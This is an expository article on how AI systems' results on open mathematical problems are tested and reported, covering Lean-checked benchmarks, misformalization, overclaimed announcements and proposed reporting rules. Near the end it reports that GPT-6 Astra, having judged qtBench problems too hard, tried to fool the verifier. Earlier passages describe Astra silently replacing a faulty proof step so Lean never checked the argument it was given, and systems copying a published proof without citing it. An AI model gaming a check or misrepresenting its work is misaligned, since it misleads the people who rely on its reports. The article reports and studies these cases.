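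With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of the set, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random sample of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 scored zero on Bloom's list with $300 per problem. The two tests have almost the same format, so the difference in scores comes mainly from the conjectures.

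Most of the OEIS conjectures have probably received little attention. The encyclopedia's entries list no links or references for 47% of them, and Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific mathematician, proposed 37% of the set. The results therefore show that models can settle many minor open questions for an average of $6 to $10 per solution. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200.

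AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of the 492 conjectures, or 9%, at a similar cost per solution. It uses an evolutionary search over partial proofs, while Adamczewski's basic setup gives a model a command line, a text editor and a display of its remaining budget. Adamczewski takes the comparison as a sign that simple tools may work better than an elaborate search. However, AlphaProof Nexus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out two to three months before GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the newer models may explain much of the gap. On the sample of 100, neither a more complex agent nor access to the research literature improved the results, which supports Adamczewski's view more directly.

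OEIS Open checked proofs with SafeVerify. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's submissions with Comparator, the total fell from 147 to 144. Comparator rejected solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs that had been too demanding for SafeVerify.

### What formal proof adds to the difficulty

A model that finds the right argument but can't write it in Lean scores zero. Writing the proof in Lean can be a large part of the work, because the model must also prove any known theorem it needs that is missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it includes a proof of a deep result missing from Mathlib.

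On such a problem, $300 might not pay for the formalization even if the model found the idea for a proof immediately. A failure can therefore mean that the mathematics was too hard, that the model was poor at Lean, or that Mathlib lacked material the proof needed. Astra's solutions to problems 74, 126 and 548 all use fairly elementary methods. This may be because gaps in Mathlib held it back on problems that need more advanced theory, or because these three problems were easier.

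Mathlib also limits which conjectures can enter the benchmark, because their statements must use only definitions already in Mathlib or short additions to them. Number theory and combinatorics, Erdős's main subjects, fit this requirement well. They also account for more than half of the statements in *Formal Conjectures*.

Unlike a record table, this format gives no credit for partial progress. Lowering the fraction in problem 1 from 0.22 to 0.1 would have been a substantial result but would have scored nothing. A proof that a conjecture implies some famous unsolved problem would also have scored nothing, although mathematicians would often treat such a proof as a final answer.

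### When the Lean statement is wrong

*Formal Conjectures* uses the term "misformalization" for a Lean statement that differs from the intended one. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required an odd coefficient for every power of *x*, but Lean assigns the coefficient 0 to every power above the polynomial's degree. Because 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

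The collection has 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures, and its contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. In about 87% of these cases, the original text was clear but the translation was wrong. Some translators had omitted a condition or forgotten that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. In other cases, the mathematical source was vague or contained an error.

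An audit of 100 of the collection's statements, none of them open conjectures, found at least 14 that did not faithfully express the intended problem. Seven differed only slightly from it and were at least as hard, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended. That rate may not apply to Bloom's list, whose statements he selected or reviewed himself. But Epoch AI warns that its own 18 translations may contain errors, and has been looking for Lean experts to review them.

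Mistakes matter more among solved conjectures than these rates suggest, because a wrong statement is often easier to settle than the right one. When Google DeepMind runs its provers on the collection, the proofs and disproofs they find mostly expose misformalizations. People therefore inspect every solution to an open conjecture before the conjecture is marked as solved. Bloom has described in ordinary mathematical language what each proof establishes for the five problems that Astra solved. This makes an unnoticed mistake less likely.

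Sometimes the original question has several reasonable readings. AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, which belong to seven problems, but it unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. In problem 741, the answer depends on the meaning of "density". The system disproved the conjecture under one reading and proved it under another, and the conjecture is still open under a third.

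Even the label "open" can be wrong. *Formal Conjectures* includes a fixed test set of 100 conjectures, all marked open when Google DeepMind released the set. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved, and three of those had already been settled in the literature.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

AI companies often publish a readable paper along with a Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can if an external force acts on the fluid. The accompanying Lean proof uses the statement from *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, so OpenAI didn't write its own formal version of the problem.

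Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean proof and found that the two don't match. As a simple example of the problem, they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of the true statement that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial is 1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean never checked the argument Astra had been given.

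This can happen whenever an AI system revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the formal proof is valid, but not whether it follows the original proof, so the easiest way to handle a faulty step may be to replace it.

In OpenAI's case, Bastounis and colleagues describe two discrepancies in detail. A lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives in terms of *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. Both arguments break the input into waves and sum a series over their frequencies. The terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency in the paper and like the inverse fourth power in Lean. The closest Lean theorem therefore doesn't verify the paper's lemma, but this mismatch doesn't suggest that the lemma is false, because both series have a finite sum.

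The second discrepancy is larger. At one point, the paper bounds an effect of the fluid's pressure using only a measure of local velocity. The Lean version also uses a measure of how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, and it proves its bound by a different argument. Neither version is simply a weaker form of the other.

Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper's proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem but want referees to examine the paper like any other. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This claim concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations go wrong in practice.

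OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). That is plausible, because one model found the solution and another did the formalization. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra did the formalization in 17 hours, after the stronger internal model had found its solution. If there are two proofs, the Lean check does not cover the one in the paper.

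This kind of mismatch can't affect scores on FrontierMath Erdős, because models submit only Lean code. It can still affect what people learn from the solutions. For example, the Lean proof for problem 74 shows that three colours are enough if *f* grows slowly enough, but gives no specific rate. Bloom writes that the argument appears to work when *f*(*n*) is about log *n*/log log *n*, but this estimate comes from his reading of the proof and Comparator has not checked it.

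## What a passed check does and does not establish

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, he attributed the discovery to the use of Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn one triple of numbers into another by polynomial formulas. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomial formulas can reverse the map. To check a counterexample, a computer only has to expand the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place.

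A passed check shows that the answer is valid. People who announce such results often also claim that the answer beats the existing record, that it is new, that it matters, that an AI system found it, and that AI can do this kind of work in general. The Jacobian conjecture is so well known that an earlier counterexample would almost certainly have been noticed, so it is easy to accept that this one is new and important. But the evidence for Claude's part in the discovery is Alpöge's own account, and one success shows little about how often Claude would succeed on other problems.

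### Six claims and who can settle them

| Claim | Settled by a program | Needed people | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is valid | The 512-point cap set, the 48-multiplication scheme, the Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Formulas that HorizonMath accepted because their digits matched | The clustered polygons that fooled AlphaEvolve's verifier |
| It beats the record | Zarankiewicz grids that reached a proven upper bound | Packings compared with a table that someone maintains | ReASearch's gains of 0.001, which rounding can explain |
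| It is new | None | All cases | AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya sets |
| It matters | None | Epoch AI's tiers, Bloom's choice of conjectures | The hypergraph problem, which Epoch AI removed after AI had solved it |
| The AI found it | GPT-6 Astra's proofs, written without human help | The M23 polynomial | AlphaEvolve's difference basis, whose main idea came from people |
| AI can do this in general | Success rates on fixed lists, such as Bloom's 68 conjectures | Deciding which other problems a list represents | The largest Finch model's average gain, which came mostly from circle packing |

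A program can determine whether an answer is valid because the problem and the answer contain everything it needs. It can also compare the answer's score with the previous record, but someone has to supply that record and may miss a better one. Zhai and colleagues, for example, overlooked Naslund's higher cap set bound. A construction that reaches a proven limit avoids this problem because no earlier result can be better.

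A result is novel only if no one has already written it down. An earlier proof may use different notation or appear in a paper on another subject, and even experts miss such papers. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, missed Bukh and Chao's work on Kakeya sets.

Ruling out help during a run makes it easier to establish who found an answer. Epoch AI had to ask the M23 team how much the AI systems had contributed, whereas GPT-6 Astra worked on Bloom's conjectures without human help or internet access. Measuring general ability requires a list of problems fixed in advance, and the result applies only to problems like those on the list. GPT-5.5, for example, settled 26% of the OEIS conjectures but none of Bloom's.

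### GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems

According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom began collecting Erdős problems in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved or forgotten. He put the list online, hardly expecting anyone else to use it. A problem was "open" on his site if he knew of no solution.

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, began using GPT-5 to look for solutions to Erdős problems, starting with problem 339, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Soon afterwards, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 more. Several OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

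Bloom objected at once, calling the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete "Embarrassing" Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*). GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

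The claim that the solutions were new was false. Nobody disputed that they were valid, since mathematicians had already published them. GPT-5 had found the papers but had not devised the proofs, and the phrase "found solutions" can mean either. A stricter verifier would not have helped, because Comparator would have accepted all ten published proofs if someone had translated them into Lean.

GPT-5's work was still useful. Tao regards literature search as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, especially where papers use inconsistent terminology. In another case, Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had solved Erdős problem 1089 without the author realizing it.

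Tao has since set up a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems. It separates AI solutions with no known earlier proof from those for which a later search found one, and it lists literature searches and formalizations separately. Tao also cautions that the problems vary enormously in difficulty, that the "open" label is provisional, and that people rarely report failed attempts.

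These caveats don't make every later success doubtful. Bloom, who had corrected Weil, singles out the AI solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183 in *FrontierMath Erdős* as a "watershed moment". All three problems were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, so an overlooked solution was much less likely.

### Tao's four shortcomings and Epoch AI's fifth

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that the evidence from AI's successes on open problems had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". *FrontierMath Erdős* lists the four shortcomings he named and adds the last one below:

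- People announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many problems AI systems attempted.
- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing power used.
- They don't publish their prompts and exchanges with the model, so mathematicians may have steered it towards the answer.
- Parts of the solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the training data.
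- Researchers don't test different models on the same problems, so it is unclear which models could have found the solution, and since when.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced on 1 August 2026, illustrates the first of these. It presents "a selection of ten results" on long-standing problems. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

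A benchmark with a fixed list of problems, a fixed budget and no human help addresses all the shortcomings except overlap with the literature, which can remain even when the problems are open. At one extreme, a model reproduces a proof from its training data, as GPT-5 did with search results. At the other, it recombines known techniques, as mathematicians also do, and this can be legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that it is often hard to tell where a solution lies between these extremes, and that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem.

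### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Their claims are far larger than in most of the earlier cases. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a bound of 2.25 on the exponent of matrix multiplication, compared with a best of 2.3713 in 2024. It also lists a proof that five colours are not enough for the plane, which would leave six or seven as the answer to the colouring question on Bloom's list.

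This time OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%.

That figure is approximate. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so it may not correspond to exactly one of the problems posed. Some families contain only partial solutions. Hindustan Times (2026) reported that 127 of the solved problems, about 3% of the problems posed, came with formal proofs.

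OpenAI has not published the problems that the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what the 9% measures. The failures could be mostly famous conjectures or mostly minor questions. It is also unclear who chose the problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably proposed them. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the success rate depends partly on how hard the questions the model proposed were.

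OpenAI also doesn't fully disclose how much computing power it used. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average per result equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but this average covers only the successes. If each failure took as long, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 32 hours for every family it published, which would still be a small amount of computing power.

The model seems to have had little human guidance. OpenAI says that most results came from one prompt to one agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a line of the prompt that tells the model to solve the problem even if it is "open". Two of the most prominent results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture, were exceptions to the usual procedure, and a person edited the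 write-up of the zeta function result. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. Nobody else can repeat a run until OpenAI releases the model.

How much the results overlap with earlier work will become clear only as specialists read them. They may also overlap with unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September, an academic who was collaborating with someone at Anthropic raised the possibility that OpenAI's model had used his unpublished research. OpenAI denies this.

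The release also doesn't allow a fair comparison with other models. Mowshowitz quotes a user who says agents running on publicly available models had already solved some of the problems. Testing those models on the 372 published families could show how many of the results needed OpenAI's unreleased model. But it could not show which model is better overall, because the set includes only problems that OpenAI's model solved. A fair test would need all 4,000 problems.

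### Withdrawals and confirmations

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and updating a citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with noticing the sign error.

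Confirmation has been slower. According to the repository, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November, up from 34% (127 of 372) if both figures count results the same way. For the rest, the evidence is the manuscripts and whatever reading of them experts have managed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

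Reading the manuscripts is hard work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he looked at and thought they cited other authors better.

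### What checking by machine gains

The three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs, as thezvi notes. A sign error can survive in a long manuscript because each reader assumes somebody else has checked the calculation, but Lean would reject the false step. Three withdrawals are too few to estimate how many of the other unformalized results are wrong, especially since experts have read only some of them. But the withdrawals show how errors spread when a system bases new papers on unchecked ones.

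First Proof, a test in which experts grade AI-written proofs, shows how much work grading takes without a machine check. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but never published the solutions. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems and received 39 submissions. Thirty referees graded them, two or three to each submission, so the round required 78 to 117 reports. At the same rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 to 2,166 reports. The organizers would also have to repeat the process for every new system. OpenAI, which entered the first round, wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is "hard to establish without expert review" for such problems.

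By contrast, checking a Hadamard matrix or a Lean proof requires no referees, and nobody has to trust the company that announced the result. This is a large gain, even though it fully covers only one of the six claims. It also makes an AI system's success rate much easier to measure, because referees' time no longer limits the number of attempts.

The gain is smaller where verifiers have loopholes or a Lean statement differs from the intended problem. Unlike a verifier, First Proof's referees also judged novelty, exposition and citations, and they could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a proof with a repairable gap. The 32 mathematicians at a Harvard summit in October similarly recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the work (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026).

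### Reporting rules that would close the gaps

The best-known rules come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine mathematicians that OpenAI helped assemble after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The group surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group urged companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing power, and avoid using the results for marketing. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI says it drew on the recommendations for its October release, but the model behind that release was unavailable to outsiders.

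The most valuable further rule would be to settle the list of problems before the run and publish the result of every attempt. Sutherland asked OpenAI to publish its failures. A company that wants to keep its list private for a time could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that doesn't reveal the list but would no longer match if the list changed. Once the company released the list, outsiders could confirm that it had not dropped any failures. They would still need to know how the company chose the problems, since easy problems produce a high success rate.

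The reported cost should cover the whole run, including failed attempts. Publishing the prompts and a record of what people did between them, such as suggesting a method, picking one of several answers or editing the write-up, would make the AI's contribution clear. With that information, Epoch AI could have based its decision about the Hadamard matrix on more than an announcement. Researchers also need to release the problem list, even if the model remains private, so that other groups can run different models and simple sampling on the same problems.

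An announcement that claims novelty could state who searched the literature, how, and up to what date. Weil could have written that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's site listed as open, which would have been accurate and still interesting. A claimed record likewise needs a source for the old value and, where possible, the result of a standard solver. For validity, Alex Townsend of Cornell University proposes announcing the results with Lean proofs first. Under that rule, the first batch would not have included the three withdrawn manuscripts.

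No reporting rule can settle whether a result matters, because that can take years to become clear. Martin Hairer, a member of AGMAI, told Hindustan Times that the importance of a problem "is eventually measured by the new avenues it opens up". Companies can still ask experts to rate a problem's importance and publish the rating before the run, as Epoch AI does. The rating may be wrong, but nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

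## Research skills these problems leave out

Before finding a record-setting object, a mathematician has usually picked one problem out of many, turned it into something they could search, and dropped the approaches that weren't working. Afterwards they have to explain the result and credit earlier work. In most of the tests described so far, people did much of this before the AI system started or after it finished, and the verifier checked only the answer.

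Problems that are checked by verifying a construction leave at least seven research skills untested: choosing a problem worth solving, formulating it so that a search can succeed, proving general or negative statements, building theory, explaining a result, relating it to earlier work, and judging when a line of work has failed. Benchmarks that use Lean test general proofs, but not most of the other skills.

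### Choosing and formulating a problem

A benchmark can't test whether a system chooses good problems if its organizers have already chosen them. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof Second Batch* that finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving theorems. They organize First Proof, the test in which experts grade AI-written proofs, but have no concrete proposal for an experiment that would measure this ability. Such an experiment would have no answer key, and mathematicians may need years to see whether a question was good.

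Formulating a problem also takes skill. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, Daniel Litt, one of the three editors of FrontierMath: Open Problems, notes that turning an open question into a form that a program can check involves "pretty interesting mathematics". People did this for every problem in that collection. A human reformulation of the uncertainty inequality also improved the bound far more than AlphaEvolve's search had.

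Richard Schwartz's contribution to First Proof also required AI systems to solve a problem but not to think of it. Schwartz had proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with triangles that a map may stretch in certain directions. AI systems could no longer quote his theorem, and the new problem needed only elementary geometry.

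### General and negative statements

Dan Romik, another of the editors, points out that the format of FrontierMath: Open Problems favours finding counterexamples over showing that all objects have some property. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which states that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. A disproof would meet the benchmark's requirement for a checkable answer, because a program could confirm that one of these zeros is off the line, but a proof would not, because it has to cover infinitely many zeros.

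A First Proof problem by Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov shows the same difference on a smaller scale. Several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each coin lands heads with probability *p*. The problem is to find all values of *p* for which, whatever the weights, the total weight of the heads is at least *p* with probability at least *p*.

One set of weights can rule out *p* = 0.4. If three coins each weigh 1/3, the heads weigh at least 0.4 only when two or more coins land heads, which happens with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, less than 0.4. A program can check this instantly, but showing that a value of *p* works requires a proof for every number of coins and every choice of weights. Milojević and Sudakov proved that all *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ work. One AI system in the test ruled out every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It also proved that two infinite families of values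 work, one of which seems to be new.

Bloom, the third editor, describes a similar limit for the whole benchmark. He writes that if AI solved every problem in it, AI would have reached or passed the frontier of research "for a certain type of question", and that constructions may suit AI particularly well.

### Constructions that carry theory

Whether AI can develop new techniques for difficult problems is still an open question for Bloom. When he wrote his commentary, he thought AI had progressed by using existing ideas, often in creative and unexpected ways. Mathematicians specialize so heavily that many connections between fields are still unexplored, and AI has been good at finding them. Verification doesn't distinguish a new connection from a new technique, so Bloom advises people to read the solutions as well as the scores.

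Constructions can be deep, because a finite object can be the missing part of a general theorem. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) showed this with AlphaEvolve.

MAX-4-CUT is the problem of sorting the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. It is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect to find a fast algorithm that always gives the best answer, and they study how close a fast algorithm can get. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the optimum is also NP-hard. AlphaEvolve helped researchers lower this threshold to 98.7%, which extends the result to weaker guarantees.

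Proofs of this kind translate a problem that researchers already know to be hard into the new one. The translation uses a gadget, a small network that stands in for one piece of the old problem. Here is a simplified example:

1. The old problem has 100 conditions, and it is hard to tell whether nearly all of them can hold at once or only about half.
2. The gadget replaces each condition with a small network. The best split of that network cuts 10 links if the condition holds and 9 if it doesn't.
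3. The best split of the combined network therefore cuts about 1,000 links in one case and about 950 in the other.
4. An algorithm that guaranteed clearly more than 95% of the optimum could tell these cases apart, so guaranteeing that much must be hard too.

A better gadget, which cuts either 8 links or 7, would change the totals to about 800 and 750 and lower the limit to 93.75%. The rest of the proof would stay the same. Nagda and colleagues call this "lifting", because improving one finite part of a proof improves a theorem about networks of every size.

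AlphaEvolve's gadget for MAX-4-CUT has 19 nodes and weighted links, some of them 1,429 times as heavy as others. There are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways to assign the nodes to four groups, so checking a gadget by brute force is slow. AlphaEvolve wrote a check that ran 10,000 times faster, which let it try larger gadgets. This was risky because the system was writing the code that scored its own gadgets, so the team rechecked the final ones with the original brute-force method.

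The same project produced networks that help determine how hard it is to certify that a random graph has no unusually large cut. Earlier researchers had conjectured that networks called Ramanujan graphs would show this to be hard if they had large enough cuts. They had found examples by computer with up to 10 nodes, and AlphaEvolve found better ones with up to 163. With a new algorithm that people developed without AI, the upper and lower bounds now agree to within the third decimal place. The hardness result still depends on the conjecture.

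In both cases, people had already developed the theory that gave the finite object its meaning. The same was true of the Ramsey bound in HorizonMath, where the model only had to choose a polynomial.

### The unit distance counterexample

The 2026 counterexample to the unit distance conjecture is stronger evidence that a construction can bring new ideas into a field. Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, almost every point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs.

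Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size gives more pairs of points that are 1 apart. Points that were 5 apart are now 1 apart, and almost every point has 12 such neighbours. Four are 5 steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are 3 steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². This gives about 6*n* pairs. Other distances give even more, so the geometric question depends on how numbers can be written as sums of two squares, which is number theory.

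Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of unit distances among *n* points in the plane grows only slightly faster than *n*, staying below *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed positive δ once *n* is large enough. Refuting this requires point sets that exceed *n*^(1+δ), for some fixed positive δ, at infinitely many values of *n*. A program that checks individual point sets could not have verified the counterexample, because the construction has to work for infinitely many *n*, which takes a proof.

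According to Bloom, the solution has shown combinatorialists how to use deep results from class field theory, an advanced part of number theory. Epoch AI cites the result as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. But Bloom mentions it as an example of a valuable new connection to existing work, so it doesn't answer his question about new techniques. Mathematicians learned what the solution was worth by studying its argument.

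### What First Proof's referees found

First Proof tests explanation and scholarship more directly. Anyone could submit solutions to the first round, in February 2026. According to Harvard FAS, some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had helped the AI. So Abouzaid and colleagues ran the systems themselves in the second round.

The 30 referees gave the most weight to correctness. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems submitted a solution that passed, meaning that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On two more problems, the best submission needed major revisions. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven problems basically right.

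The time people had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it. One system solved a problem about random equations that had taken its three authors four to five weeks, and the system's new approach impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth that had taken him about two weeks at a third of his time.

The referees often complained that the proofs gave routine steps in great detail but rushed the hardest ones. Sometimes a system wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" without giving them. One correct solution was so pedantic that the referees found it hard to follow.

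Citations were worse, with referees finding missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 submissions. Three systems solved Schwartz's problem by adapting his published Möbius band proof, but two of them never cited it. One of these two followed parts of his paper line by line and copied his labels. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human author would have faced a plagiarism complaint.

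That submission still passed, because the rules barred referees from rating a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions" for poor writing or citations. The seven passes are therefore weak evidence of good exposition or scholarship, which the referees addressed mainly in their comments.

Knowing the literature can also lead to better mathematics. The system that did well on the weighted coins had used a version of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a well-known problem in combinatorics, without recognizing it. If it had recognized the conjecture, it could have found a published partial result and used it to prove the statement for all *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, as Milojević and Sudakov had.

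### The cost of human grading

Running the four systems cost about $9,100 in total. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working from a single prompt, cost $117 for all ten problems, while a more elaborate UCLA system using the same model cost $4,799.

Grading mainly required the referees' time, for which they received modest research funding. They met at Harvard for two days. If all 30 attended both days, they spent 60 working days on 39 submissions, or about a day and a half on each. Generating one submission with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost less than $12. These figures do not include the work of recruiting referees, collecting unpublished problems and checking the human solutions, which the organizers have to repeat for a new round.

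### Finding a rule that explains something

qtBench, a set of 29 open problems and one solved problem in combinatorics, tests a different kind of explanation. Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026), in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, ask AI systems for simple rules that explain why certain polynomials have the coefficients they do.

One of their examples, already solved, is the polynomial 1 + 2*q* + *q*² + *q*³. Its coefficients add up to 5, which is also the number of paths from the bottom left corner of a 3-by-3 grid to the top right that move only up or right and never pass below the diagonal. The coefficients 1, 2, 1 and 1 count the paths that have 0, 1, 2 and 3 whole squares, respectively, between them and the diagonal.

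A program could also reproduce the polynomial by sorting the five paths arbitrarily into groups of 1, 2, 1 and 1, but this would explain nothing. The experts Cainelli and colleagues consulted had no formal criterion for telling a meaningful rule from an arbitrary one. A Lean proof could show that a rule gives the right polynomials for every grid size, but not that it is a good explanation.

qtBench therefore uses both a verifier and a language model that looks for cheating. In a trial with 102 invented submissions, the language model correctly identified all 51 cheats. However, GPT-6 Astra had written the submissions as well as judging them, and the functions were fairly simple. Cainelli and colleagues still want an expert to review anything that passes.

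Astra had two hours for each problem, and none of its answers passed both checks. OpenAI then tried its internal models and returned proposals for 21 problems. Cainelli and colleagues consider ten genuine solutions and four cheating, and are still assessing the other seven. These judgments are informal, and outsiders can't repeat the runs.

The benchmark requires a rule that fits the available data, but not a proof that the rule always works. It therefore tests a limited form of conjecture-making, one of the abilities that Abouzaid and colleagues don't yet know how to measure. People still chose the polynomials and decided what kind of explanation to look for.

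People also have to make the answers usable. Cainelli and colleagues found OpenAI's proposals poorly written and say that understanding and rewriting them will take substantial work, which Tao calls "proof digestion". The "bigger problems" in the full title of their paper are whether AI should solve a large share of a field's open problems, how to release the results, who should digest them and who should get the credit. The team proposes giving the solutions to researchers willing to study them, write them up and present them at conferences. They also want mathematicians to place more value on choosing questions and explaining answers.

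### Recognizing that an approach has failed

Sucharit Sarkar's First Proof problem shows how researchers change course. He and his co-authors wanted to know whether a certain family of spaces can always be shrunk to a point. They proved a weaker property in about an hour and spent two or three more hours trying to extend the proof. Then they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. A grade for the final answer would not measure how well they judged when to stop trying to extend the proof.

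On another First Proof problem, a system from Princeton tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer. Technical faults may be partly to blame, rather than bad judgment alone, because the system's developers reported faults that corrupted some of its runs.

The qtBench runs provide clearer evidence. Astra's reasoning traces show that it often decided a problem was too hard, gave up and tried to fool the verifier. The instructions had explained what counted as cheating, and Astra had recognized cheats reliably in the trial. Cainelli and colleagues therefore regard the cheating as an alignment problem rather than a lack of understanding. Admitting failure would have been more useful to a researcher, but the benchmark gives no credit for it.

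OpenAI's internal models did better on three of the problems by showing that no solution exists. For one problem, they found a case outside the tested range in which the polynomial has a coefficient of −528. The coefficient is supposed to count objects, so it should never be negative. Cainelli and colleagues say the three counterexamples are of considerable value to the field. The verifier would not have found them, because it compares a proposed rule only with polynomials already computed.

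### The Fields medallists' letter

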